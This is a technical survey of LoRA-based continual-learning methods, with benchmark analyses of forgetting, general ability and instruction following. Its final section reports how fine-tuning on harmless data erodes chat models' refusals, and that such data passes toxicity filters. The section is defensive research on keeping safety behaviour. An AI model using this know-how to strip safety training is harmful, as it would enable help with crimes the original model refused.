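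Training on later tasks can also improve performance on earlier ones. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses one subspace for all tasks and gives each task its own coefficients within it. With RoBERTa-base, the score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, rose from 56.0 to 59.8 as later tasks refined the subspace. Exact input-side orthogonality would prevent this gain because it leaves the outputs for old inputs unchanged.

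One compromise is to allow a direction along which old inputs are nonzero, if new inputs are much larger along it. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) chooses one adapter's reading directions to maximize the squared size of the new inputs along them relative to that of all old inputs. A second adapter reads the leading directions of all tasks together, so that knowledge can be shared between tasks.

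### ASO-LoRA: a weaker penalty for related tasks

ASO-LoRA, which Wang, Han and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2026, keeps O-LoRA's penalty but weakens it for each old task that resembles the new one. The loss for task t is

L = −Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)² Σⱼₖ [(AᵢAₜᵀ)ⱼₖ]²,

where wᵢ is the similarity between old task i and the new task. With λ = 0.5, an old task with w = 0.8 gets an effective weight of 0.02, and one with w = 0.2 gets 0.32.

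To compute wᵢ, the method runs the new task's examples through the base model twice, once with old adapter i attached and once with the new adapter. Each time, it estimates how much every neuron in the feed-forward layers contributes to the correct answer. If a neuron's normal activation is n, its attribution score is

(n/20) Σₘ ∂P(mn/20)/∂n, with m running from 1 to 20,

where P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the given activation. The sum approximates the total effect of raising the neuron from zero to n. The similarity wᵢ is the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. The calculation needs no old data, but the trainer must keep every old adapter separately.

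Wang, Han and colleagues motivate the method by observing that, of two T5-Large models, the one with the higher average score had more similar output distributions across tasks. This is weak evidence for sharing directions, because it compares only two models and a better model may follow the required answer format more consistently. They also report that tasks with higher similarity had better results, with a correlation of 0.94 on the four-task benchmark and 0.74 on the 15-task one. The four-task correlation has a p-value of 0.20, which is what three data points would give. The 15-task correlation has firmer statistical support but does not show that weakening the penalty caused the better results.

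With T5-Large, ASO-LoRA averaged 77.0 on the four tasks and O-LoRA 75.3. ASO-LoRA scored 0.6 points higher than O-LoRA in the first task order, 0.6 lower in the second and 5.2 higher in the third. The whole average gain comes from Amazon reviews in the third order, where O-LoRA scored 33.3 and ASO-LoRA 55.1. O-LoRA had averaged 4.2 points more on the same order in 2023, so the gain may be due to an unlucky O-LoRA run. On the 15 tasks, ASO-LoRA averaged 0.6 points higher than O-LoRA, but it scored 2.1 points lower in one of the three orders and forgot more over the last two tasks in another.

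The results with Llama-2-7B are also mixed. ASO-LoRA beat O-LoRA by 60.9 to 55.5 on the 15 tasks and by 76.0 to 75.1 on the four tasks. But on the four tasks, a single adapter trained throughout reached 77.2 with no separation. Wang, Han and colleagues did not compare ASO-LoRA with O-LoRA at a uniformly lower λ, so it is unclear whether measuring similarity helps or whether O-LoRA's penalty was just too strong.

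### CoDe-LoRA: shared and separate adapters side by side

CoDe-LoRA trains two adapters on each task. One belongs to a shared branch that carries on from task to task, and the other is a task-specific adapter that the trainer then freezes and stores. After task t, the method takes the shared branch's change ΔW, removes the part that lies in the output directions U already used by the accumulated weights, and merges the rest:

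ΔW_new = ΔW − UUᵀΔW

W_shared ← √((t − 1)/t) W_shared + (1/√t) ΔW_new.

The two factors keep the shared weights from growing without limit, but they also shrink everything learned earlier. Each task's contribution has a weight of 0.5 after four tasks and 0.26 after 15. The projection acts on the output side, so it does not protect old inputs. In one ablation, removing the projection and this scaling raised the shared branch's own score from 75.6 to 76.7 on four tasks and from 63.8 to 66.3 on 15.

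At inference, a router compares an embedding of the input with stored averages for each task. In the basic version, the input goes to the closest task's adapter if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.75 and to the shared branch otherwise. The main experiments use a statistical classifier as the router and, for classification tasks, combine the two branches' scores for each permitted answer.

The table compares the complete method with each branch alone. Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026, is the newest model Liu and colleagues tested.

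| Method | T5-Large, four tasks | T5-Large, 15 tasks | Qwen3.5-4B, four tasks | Qwen3.5-4B, 15 tasks | Qwen3.5-4B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 60.2 |
| Shared branch only | 75.6 | 65.0 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 56.8 |
| Task adapters only | 79.3 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 64.2 |
| CoDe-LoRA | 80.4 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement over O-LoRA comes from the separate task adapters. The router activates one at a time, so they do not interfere with one another and need no orthogonality. On Qwen3.5-4B, the shared branch added only 0.4 and 0.2 points on the classification benchmarks and nothing on TRACE. Liu and colleagues designed CoDe-LoRA to overcome the limits of separation, but these results support separating tasks more than sharing between them.

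The shared branch holds some useful information. On T5-Large, always picking the better of the two branches for each example would have improved the score by 4.7 points on four tasks and 9.5 on 15. No selection rule achieved this gain, and the best confidence threshold on development data was the one that never used the shared branch. Once the router was accurate, combining the branches' answer scores added 0.13 points on four tasks and 0.77 on 15, nearly all of it from CB and COPA, which have very few training examples. Starting new adapters from what had been learned on related tasks raised the 15-task score by 2.3 points, but 93% of that gain came from CB. Sharing may therefore be most useful for tasks with little training data.

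The method depends on good routing. The cosine router sent 10.1% of inputs on the 15-task benchmark to the wrong adapter, which lowered the score by 4.7 points. It confused related tasks most, sending 22.7% of MNLI inputs to the adapter for RTE, which also tests logical relations between sentences. The statistical classifier misrouted 1.2% of inputs, which lowered the score by 0.2 points. An evaluation pass took about 1.4 times as long as with O-LoRA.

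### OA-Adapter: a different rank for each layer and task

O-LoRA gives every layer and task the same rank, though some may need fewer directions. Wan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Adaptive Adapter Tuning in Orthogonal Subspaces for Continual Learning in LLMs*, propose OA-Adapter, which adjusts the number during training. It is not LoRA in the strict sense, because it transforms a layer's representation x instead of adding to a weight matrix:

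y = x + BΓAx.

A and B read and write as before, and Γ is a diagonal matrix with one factor γᵢ per direction. Each factor comes from a trainable number gᵢ and a trainable threshold τ:

γᵢ = sign(gᵢ) max(|gᵢ| − τ, 0).

With g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.05) and τ = 0.1, the factors are 0.4, −0.1 and 0, so the third direction is off. While it is off, its entry in g receives no gradient, but the direction can still become active again if τ falls. At τ = 0.03, its factor would be 0.02. Each adapter module has its own τ, so the number of active directions can differ between layers and tasks.

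The orthogonality penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of the new B and those of each old BΓ. Directions that an old task switched off become zero columns in BΓ, so later tasks can use them without penalty. However, like CoDe-LoRA's projection, the penalty applies to the output side.

On the four-task benchmark, OA-Adapter started with 16 directions per module and ended with an average of 9.95. With T5-Large, it averaged 76.0, compared with 75.3 for O-LoRA at rank 16, and used 58.5% fewer parameters (1.96 million instead of 4.72 million). Dropping directions explains only part of the saving, because with all 16 OA-Adapter would have had about 3.15 million parameters, already a third fewer than O-LoRA. On 15 tasks, OA-Adapter scored 69.2 and O-LoRA scored 68.7.

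In the ablation, adapters with no orthogonality penalty averaged 57.1 on the four tasks. Adding the penalty raised the average to 73.3, and making the directions adjustable raised it to 76.0. Adjustable directions helped only when the threshold was trainable. Fixed thresholds gave averages between 71.3 and 72.9, below the score with all 16 directions active. Modules for the first task switched off more directions than those for later tasks, which Wan and colleagues attribute to later tasks also having to preserve earlier knowledge. However, the main loss doesn't penalize the number of active directions, so the final number of active directions doesn't directly measure how many a task needs.

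### Choosing for two sequences

Suppose a trainer has a model with 4096 inputs per layer, expects 12 tasks and may keep a small test set for each. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

In the first sequence, the model sorts customer messages for 12 similar shops into the same topics. At rank 8, O-LoRA's adapters would occupy 96 directions, or 2.3% of the space. If the first shop's inputs fill 200 directions and each later shop adds 20, InfLoRA would store 420, about 10%. Both methods leave enough room. But InfLoRA would remove most of what the new messages have in common with the old ones, and the new adapter probably needs that information to sort them.

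A single adapter trained throughout is a sensible first choice here. Suppose its best scores average 85 and it loses 2 points to forgetting, while O-LoRA's best scores average 84 and it loses 1. The final averages would be 85 − 2 × 11/12 = 83.2 and 84 − 1 × 11/12 = 83.1, so O-LoRA's extra storage and tuning would gain nothing. If two shops want different answers to the same message, each message must be identified by shop, and separate adapters become the better choice.

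The second sequence consists of 12 unrelated tasks, such as summarizing meetings, completing code and simplifying German text. If each task adds 200 directions, InfLoRA would store 2400 of the 4096 by the end. A single adapter's best scores might average 60, and it might forget an average of 15 points on the first 11 tasks, which gives a final average of 60 − 15 × 11/12 = 46.3. If InfLoRA's best scores average 57 and it forgets only 3 points, it would finish at 54.3, so separation is clearly worthwhile here despite the lower best scores.

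If the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart, the trainer could also test separate adapters with a router, which did better than O-LoRA on TRACE with Qwen3.5-4B, and use the test sets to measure how often the router picks the wrong adapter. The choice matters more if the sequence continues beyond 20 such tasks, because InfLoRA would then need a lower threshold or a limit on its stored subspace, while routed adapters would need only more storage and a router that can still tell the tasks apart.

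## Keeping general knowledge and instruction following

A new adapter can be exactly orthogonal to every earlier adapter and still damage knowledge the model gained before the first task. O-LoRA's penalty cannot protect what the model learned in pretraining, such as arithmetic and world history, because no adapter records the directions the model uses for it. InfLoRA has the same gap because its protected subspace covers only the inputs of tasks in the sequence.

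Wang and colleagues argue in the O-LoRA paper that LoRA is less prone to forgetting pretrained knowledge because it freezes the pretrained weights. This is true only in the sense that a trainer can remove the adapter and get the original model back. While the adapter is active, it can change a layer's output as much as changing the pretrained weights would.

### MMLU before and after a sequence

In the O-LoRA paper, Wang and colleagues tested general knowledge once, on the LLaMA-7B model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca and then on the four classification tasks. They used MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and gave the model no worked examples.

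| Model | MMLU | Average on the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 34.4 | – |
| After Alpaca | 37.5 | – |
| After the sequence, one shared adapter | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| After the sequence, separate adapters | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| After the sequence, O-LoRA | 33.6 | 76.8 |

O-LoRA preserved far more than the other two methods, but it did not fully prevent the loss. Random guessing would score 25%, so the Alpaca-tuned model started 12.5 points above chance and finished 8.6 points above it. It finished below the untuned model, so training on the task sequence removed more than the 3.1 points that Alpaca tuning had added.

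Separate adapters without the penalty scored 5.3 points more than a shared adapter, and the penalty added another 5.0. The second gain is harder to explain, because the penalty contains no information about pretrained knowledge. If the trainer counts the Alpaca adapter as the first in the sequence, the penalty also keeps later adapters away from the directions that instruction tuning used. The penalty may also have reduced the total change to the model.

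MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a model that guessed at random would almost always score between 24 and 26. The shared adapter's score of 23.3 suggests that the model lost knowledge and also picked up a systematic habit, such as always choosing the same letter or answering in a form that the scoring doesn't accept. The classification tasks could have caused this, because they trained the model to reply with labels such as "negative".

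### General ability on TRACE

*TRACE*, whose eight tasks are much more varied, measures the change in a model's general ability after the sequence as

Δ = (1/M) Σᵢ (score on test i after the sequence − score on test i before it),

where M is the number of tests. A negative value is a loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define the changes in instruction following and safety with the same formula, applied to other test sets.

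Six tests measure general ability: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions about passages in 11 languages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense). The table shows how Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on each test changed after training on the TRACE sequence. The first three rows come from *TRACE*, the next four from Liang and Li, and the last from Nayak and colleagues, whose method is adaptive SVD fine-tuning.

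| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | BoolQ | PIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA adapter | −4.3 | −11.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 | −17.1 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.1 | −22.6 | −10.1 | +9.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 | −2.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | +0.5 | −23.1 | −3.6 | +8.1 | +5.2 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| O-LoRA | −13.3 | −13.1 | −5.0 | −4.0 | −13.6 | −2.5 | −8.6 |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA adapters | −12.8 | −8.0 | −3.6 | +1.6 | −10.8 | −1.7 | −5.9 |
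| InfLoRA | −5.3 | −10.9 | −4.2 | +3.8 | −5.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| GainLoRA with InfLoRA adapters | −1.9 | −5.2 | −2.7 | +4.4 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Adaptive SVD | +1.1 | −18.4 | −6.0 | +12.3 | +6.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

O-LoRA lost slightly more general ability than a shared adapter, and three times as much on MMLU. This is the opposite of the 2023 result. The comparison is rough because the two TRACE rows come from different papers, whose training settings may have differed, but it leaves little reason to rely on O-LoRA's penalty to protect general knowledge.

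InfLoRA lost less than half as much as O-LoRA. One plausible reason is that InfLoRA probably stores the directions of common words after the first few tasks, and those directions also matter for general questions. GainLoRA's gates improved all six scores with either type of adapter, although its constraints cover only inputs from earlier tasks. A general question may resemble the training tasks so little that the gates mostly stay closed.

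Adaptive SVD has the best mean in the table even though its GSM8K score fell from 26.1 to 7.7, because gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ offset the loss. Unprotected full fine-tuning produced similar gains, so they are not evidence that adaptive SVD preserves knowledge. The average change on GSM8K and BBH alone was −12.2 for adaptive SVD, −9.1 for O-LoRA and −3.9 for GainLoRA with InfLoRA adapters. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether the model is needed for reasoning or for reading passages.

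Which method loses more also depends on the model. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, full fine-tuning lost an average of 13.3 points and a shared adapter 7.8, the opposite of the order in the table. Full fine-tuning lost more than the shared adapter in three of the five chat models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, and less in the other two. On GSM8K, however, the shared adapter retained more in all five.

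### Why mathematics suffers most

Replay barely improved GSM8K scores, though it raised scores on TRACE's own tasks. This is probably because the training answers in TRACE's two arithmetic tasks give only the final number, which trains the model to answer without working through the problem. GSM8K's test prompts include worked solutions for the model to imitate, and a model that skips the steps will make more mistakes.

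Changes in scores during the sequence support this explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked BBH scores after each task and found that they rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include reasoning, and fell after the others. Format can also make a skill seem to disappear. During full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy in classifying central bank statements fell from 65.8% to zero after ScienceQA. It rose to 59.5% after the next task, arithmetic, without further training on those statements.

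Wang, Zhang and colleagues then changed the training answers instead of the training method. GPT-4 wrote a line of reasoning for each example, and they checked its conclusions against the correct answers. They also reviewed 100 samples by hand and approved 94. A model trained on these answers scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than one trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, recovering more than half of the drop. However, it trained on only 500 examples per task, compared with 5000 for full fine-tuning, and less training also tends to do less damage. Even so, adding reasoning to the data is worth trying before a more complex method, particularly when the new task involves calculation.

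Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in TyDiQA scores to the Chinese and German tasks in the sequence, but answer format may also explain part of it. TyDiQA is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a chat model that learns to answer more briefly can score higher without understanding more.

### Instruction following and safety on TRACE

To test instruction following, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 175 prompts from Self-Instruct, on subjects such as email and programming, and 300 from LIMA, mostly from question-and-answer forums. To test safety, they used CoNa, which has 178 instructions that ask for hateful speech. GPT-4 compared each answer with the original model's answer and judged it a win, a tie or a loss. They reported the percentages of wins, ties and losses, not the score differences in the formula.

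Nayak and colleagues give these percentages for comparisons with Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Instructions: win / tie / lose | Safety: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA adapter | 3 / 4 / 94 | 0 / 86 / 14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 14 / 34 / 53 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 10 / 18 / 72 | 0 / 88 / 12 |
| Adaptive SVD | 24 / 56 / 20 | 18 / 78 / 4 |

The shared adapter almost always gave worse answers to instructions than the original model. Its general ability fell by just 7 points on average, so a trainer who checks only multiple-choice tests may not notice the worse answers. Adaptive SVD did much better, with slightly more wins than losses.

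The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. In another comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that replay lost on 55% of instructions rather than 72%. GPT-4's judgments may also reflect length and style, so a model trained to write one-line answers could lose to a longer answer even when its own is correct.

In the safety comparison for adaptive SVD, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers in 18% of cases, which is odd because a method that only preserves behaviour should produce ties. The new answers may have been clearer refusals, or they may have been judged differently from those in the other rows. The test also covers only requests for hateful speech, which are a small part of safety, and dedicated safety studies have found losses that it would miss.

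Liang and Li tested O-LoRA, InfLoRA and GainLoRA for general ability on TRACE, but not for instruction following or safety. None of their six tests requires an open-ended answer of the kind GPT-4 judged, although they describe the tests as covering "general abilities, such as instruction-following". A good score for GainLoRA in the first table therefore does not show that it would avoid the shared adapter's 94% losses.

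### OPLoRA: leaving the strongest directions alone

Several methods use the model's weights as a substitute record of what it knows. They start from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix,

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

with orthonormal input directions vᵢ, orthonormal output directions uᵢ and singular values σᵢ in descending order. An input vᵢ produces the output σᵢuᵢ. The methods assume that the directions with the largest singular values hold the most important knowledge, and they keep new training away from them.

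Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, apply this idea to LoRA. The trainer decomposes each weight matrix once and collects its k strongest output directions in U and its k strongest input directions in V. The update then becomes

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) BA (I − VVᵀ),

and the trainer optimizes A and B as usual. The projection on the right removes the protected directions from the input before A reads it. The projection on the left removes the protected directions from what B writes.

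For each protected pair, this gives ΔWvᵢ = 0 and uᵢᵀΔW = 0. The input vᵢ therefore still produces σᵢuᵢ, and the adapter never changes the output along uᵢ, whatever the input. Xiong and Xie prove from this that all k singular values and their directions are preserved. Projecting only on the left would not be enough, because the adapter could still add output in an unprotected direction when the input is vᵢ.

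The guarantee is exact for any A and B, so, unlike O-LoRA's penalty, it needs no weight λ, and rescaling the factors can't weaken it. But it doesn't ensure that the protected directions stay dominant. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and the method protects the first. If training adds 15 to the second multiplier, the new matrix still multiplies the first coordinate by 10 but multiplies the second by 16, so the layer now responds most strongly to the second.

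Xiong and Xie also propose a measure of interference,

ρₖ = ‖UUᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

which is the share of the update's squared size that lies in the k strongest output directions. A random update to a layer with 4096 outputs would have an expected ρₖ of 16/4096, or 0.4%, at k = 16 and 3.1% at k = 128. The measure is useful for diagnosing ordinary LoRA. It says little about how well OPLoRA works, because the projection on the left forces it to zero whether or not the model forgets. It also ignores the input side, which determines whether the adapter reacts to an old input at all.

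Xiong and Xie tested OPLoRA on LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned for commonsense reasoning, mathematics or Python programming. They used k = 16 and k = 128 throughout without tuning either value. In the version published at AAAI in March 2026, they report significantly less forgetting than with existing forms of LoRA and competitive scores on the new tasks.

The baselines include methods that start the adapter in different directions. PiSSA starts it in the strongest singular directions, on the view that changing them brings LoRA closer to full fine-tuning. MiLoRA starts it in the weakest ones but doesn't keep it there during training. LoRA-Null starts it in directions that are nearly absent from a sample of the model's activations, which is closer to InfLoRA's approach.

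These experiments fine-tune each model for a single domain rather than a sequence. If a trainer kept the original U and V throughout a sequence, every update would leave the same pretrained directions unchanged, and storage wouldn't grow. But the adapters for different tasks could still interfere with one another in the remaining directions. A natural combination would add V to InfLoRA's protected subspace, so that a new reading matrix avoids both the earlier tasks' inputs and the strongest pretrained directions. KeepLoRA already does something similar for vision-language models.

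### Adaptive SVD: protecting directions in full fine-tuning

Nayak and colleagues train the full weight matrices and use no adapters. Before each task, the trainer decomposes the current weights, which include the changes from earlier tasks, and decides how many of the strongest directions to protect in each layer. During training, every gradient G becomes

G − UUᵀGVVᵀ,

where U and V again contain the protected output and input directions.

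The number of protected directions depends on how similar a layer's output is to its input. Nayak and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the two on data from the previous task, then rescale these scores so that they average 1 across layers. A layer with score I protects a share

0.1 + 0.7 × I

of its directions. The reasoning is that a layer whose output resembles its input mostly passes information on, so changing it would distort that information. A layer with a score of 0.5 protects 45% of its directions and an average layer protects 80%. The paper calls 80% an upper bound, but a layer with a score of 1.2 would protect 94%. The similarity is also undefined for matrices with different numbers of inputs and outputs, such as those in Llama's feed-forward layers.

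An alternative rule ignores similarity and protects the strongest (i − 1)/n of the directions for task i in a sequence of n. Nayak and colleagues found that both rules worked well. But the alternative rule protects no directions during the first task, so the model's original knowledge is unprotected. In an eight-task sequence, it doesn't protect half of the directions until the fifth task. The rule therefore suits a trainer who cares more about the new tasks than about preserving general ability. It also requires knowing n in advance.

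### CLoRA: a penalty on chosen directions

CLoRA (Controlled LoRA, ACL 2025) adds a loss penalty that pushes the update to map a chosen set of input directions to zero. This is meant to limit changes in the layer's output while restricting learning as little as possible.

As with O-LoRA's penalty, some overlap can remain. CLoRA also protects specific knowledge only if the chosen directions reflect that knowledge. In a layer with 4096 inputs, 128 random directions contain on average only 3.1% of an input's squared length, so preserving the layer's response to them would protect little unless old inputs happened to be large along them.

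### What the projections remove

The formulas for OPLoRA and adaptive SVD look similar but remove different amounts of the update. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, its singular directions are the coordinate axes, and each method protects the first input and the first output. Let every entry of the unconstrained update be 1. The table shows what remains of the update under each method and how that changes the layer's output for an input along each axis.

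| Projection | First row | Second row | Change for input (1, 0) | Change for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Adaptive SVD | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output side only | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Input side only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| OPLoRA, both sides | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Adaptive SVD removes only the top-left entry, which links the protected input to the protected output. The protected input still produces a new output in the second coordinate, so the layer's response to it changes. OPLoRA leaves only the bottom-right entry. If CLoRA's penalty fully succeeded for the first input direction, the first column would be zero, as in the input-side row.

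For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The adaptive SVD update changes the rows of W to (10, 1) and (1, 2), which raises its largest singular value from 10 to about 10.12 and turns the corresponding direction by 7 degrees. With OPLoRA, the rows become (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the largest singular value and its direction stay the same.

In exchange, adaptive SVD leaves much more room for learning than projecting on both sides. If 80% of a square matrix's input directions and 80% of its output directions are protected, adaptive SVD blocks 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the possible update and leaves 36%. Projecting on both sides leaves 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

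Nayak and colleagues may not have run the method their formula describes. In one ablation, they freeze the strong singular vectors and train the weak ones without a projection, and accuracy on the standard classification benchmark falls from 79.6% to 31.2%. They attribute the drop to the weak vectors drifting into the space of the strong ones. This explanation fits an implementation that stores the strong and weak vectors separately and normally keeps the trained vectors orthogonal to the frozen ones. The update would then avoid the protected directions on both sides, as in OPLoRA. In either version, AdamW can restore part of what the projection removed, as Adam can in GORP.

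### Do large singular values mark important knowledge?

A singular value measures how strongly a layer amplifies a direction, not how often inputs point that way. In the example where W multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the input (0.1, 3) produces the output (1, 3), so most of the output comes from the weaker direction. An OPLoRA update that adds 1 to the bottom-right entry would change this output to (1, 6) while leaving the strongest direction intact. The protection works only if the inputs that matter lie mostly along the protected directions.

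Nayak and colleagues offer evidence from pruning IBM's Granite 8B. They removed the weakest singular directions from one matrix in one layer at a time and tested the model on six difficult benchmarks. They could remove 99% of the directions from one feed-forward matrix in layer 34 without lowering the model's average score, and some other cuts improved it.

Their results for the key matrices of the attention layers are less favourable. The average fell below the original model's in nine of 12 cases after removing 10% of the directions, and in ten of 12 after removing 99%. The table doesn't give the size of these drops, which may have been tiny, but it doesn't support a general claim that weak directions are unused. Cutting one matrix also doesn't show what would happen if training changed every matrix at once.

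Pruning a direction is also a different change from fine-tuning along it. Removing a weak direction vᵢ changes the output by at most σᵢ times the input's component along vᵢ, and σᵢ is small, whereas training can add a much larger multiplier along the same direction. Because of this problem, Nayak and colleagues also measured how much of an old task's input lay along each singular direction, without multiplying by σᵢ. For the matrix in layer 34, the values for the three strongest directions were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8.

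This is the right measurement, and the steep fall is encouraging, but small components add up. The squares of those three numbers total about 3411, so 4000 other directions with a component of only 1 each would together contain more of the input's squared length than the top three. The measurement also covers only one matrix, which tolerated pruning unusually well, so other layers could be quite different.

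The theoretical argument for the assumption goes through curvature. After a model has learned a task, a small weight change Δ raises that task's loss by roughly

½ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A trainer should therefore avoid directions in which H is large. Computing H for a language model is too expensive, so Nayak and colleagues substitute the singular directions of W, citing earlier evidence that the two often overlap.

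For a linear layer, however, K-FAC, a standard approximation to H, combines the average of hhᵀ over the inputs h with the average of δδᵀ over the output gradients δ. The weights W affect these averages only indirectly. This is a reason to record the inputs themselves, as InfLoRA does, rather than infer them from the weights. Nayak and colleagues also conclude that their method must forget less than ordinary fine-tuning because its upper bound on forgetting is lower, but a method with a higher bound may still forget less in practice.

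Another of their ablations suggests that useful knowledge extends well beyond the strongest directions. With LLaMA-2 7B, halving the protected shares reduced average accuracy on the classification benchmark from 79.6% to 51.5%. On average, 40% of a layer's directions were still protected, so the earlier tasks must have depended heavily on the rest. OPLoRA protects only 0.4% or 3.1% of the directions in a layer with 4096 inputs. It may not need to protect as many, because LoRA changes the model less freely than full fine-tuning does, but it would be risky to assume that k = 16 covers most of a model's knowledge.

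There is also no clear cutoff between important and unimportant directions. Nayak and colleagues tried a threshold from random matrix theory that separates signal from noise, but every direction in every Granite 8B matrix counted as signal. They point out that the theory assumes a matrix's entries are independent, which isn't true of trained weights. Anyone using either method therefore has to choose the number of protected directions by experiment.

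The trainer can check the choice without the original training data by running a small sample of general text through the original model, collecting the inputs h to each layer, and measuring what share of their squared length lies along the protected directions. If the share is low, adding the sample's leading directions to the protected subspace addresses the problem more directly than raising k. The sample will miss rare subjects, so the trainer still needs to test the model on general ability and open-ended instructions after training.

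### Availability in fine-tuning libraries

Nayak and colleagues published their code, and Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used and maintained fine-tuning library, includes their method as OSF (orthogonal subspace fine-tuning). This makes it the easiest of the three methods to try without research code. Repeatedly decomposing large matrices can take a lot of compute, and Nayak and colleagues suggest restricting the method to some layers, such as the attention projections.

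Xiong and Xie describe OPLoRA as a one-line change to LoRA. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, storing U and V takes about 131,000 numbers at k = 16 and 1.05 million at k = 128, or 0.8% and 6.3% of the matrix's size. After training, one can replace B with (I − UUᵀ)B and A with A(I − VVᵀ) and discard the projections. The result is an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank, which any software that supports LoRA can load or merge.

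## Keeping safety behaviour through repeated customization

Suppose a company downloads a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. The company customizes it for medical questions, then for legal work, then for writing code. All the training data are harmless, but the final model may help with a crime that the original would have refused to discuss. Screening the data with toxicity filters does not prevent this, because the filters detect harmful text. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety can pass through them.

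### Safety training as the first task

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the decline in safety behaviour after customization as ordinary forgetting. Safety training is the first task, with harmful requests as inputs and refusals as correct answers, and customization follows. They aim to keep the loss on the safety examples close to its value before customization.

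An adapter method can protect this first task only if it has a record of the directions the task used. O-LoRA has no such record, because developers usually release a chat model as finished weight matrices, with no separate adapter for safety. The first customization is then trained without an orthogonality penalty, and the second avoids only the directions of the first. The penalty could cover safety if the company did the safety training with a LoRA adapter and kept the reading matrix.

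With InfLoRA, a trainer could protect safety behaviour without the developer's data, as with general knowledge. The trainer would run a few hundred harmful requests and refusals through the original model and add the leading input directions to the protected subspace M before the first customization. New adapters would then barely change the model's response to similar requests. This would reduce plasticity, because harmful and harmless requests can share most of their words, as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" do. This variant of InfLoRA appears to be untested.

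O-LoRA has given mixed results in preserving safety when it has no record of the model's safety training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. The model's safety score (higher is better) fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and to 48.7 with O-LoRA. O-LoRA did better in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, where Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models in four stages, on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 36.7% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and 16.5% with O-LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 44.2% and 23.3%.

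The results behind these averages vary widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points for O-LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. On that model, O-LoRA also forgot more of the tasks themselves, at 11.4 points compared with 1.7 for ordinary LoRA. Its effect on safety may be a side effect of restraining later adapters, or the adapter for general instructions may have captured some directions that refusals also depend on.

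### How much customization removes

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give the most detailed account of how the order of harmless tasks affects safety. For each of three tasks (code completion, German summarization and science questions), they trained a rank-16 adapter on 5000 examples for three epochs and merged it into the model before starting the next task. They gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and had another model judge the answers. Averaged over the six task orders, the attack success rate (the share of harmful answers) rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. The table groups the final rates, in percent, by the last task. Each task comes last in two orders.

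| Last task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 57.9 and 67.1 | 19.6 and 24.6 |
| German summarization | 62.5 and 73.8 | 27.9 and 33.8 |
| Science questions | 74.6 and 76.2 | 43.3 and 52.1 |

The damage depends on earlier tasks as well as the last one. On Llama-3-8B, training on science questions added 4.6 points when it came first but 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last, so earlier customization had made the model easier to damage. A later task can also undo some of the harm. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final code training. With 240 requests, the 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 6 points, so smaller differences between orders could be due to chance.

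Models can lose safety behaviour even when the tasks don't vary. Three successive batches of code examples, 5000 in total, raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six task orders.

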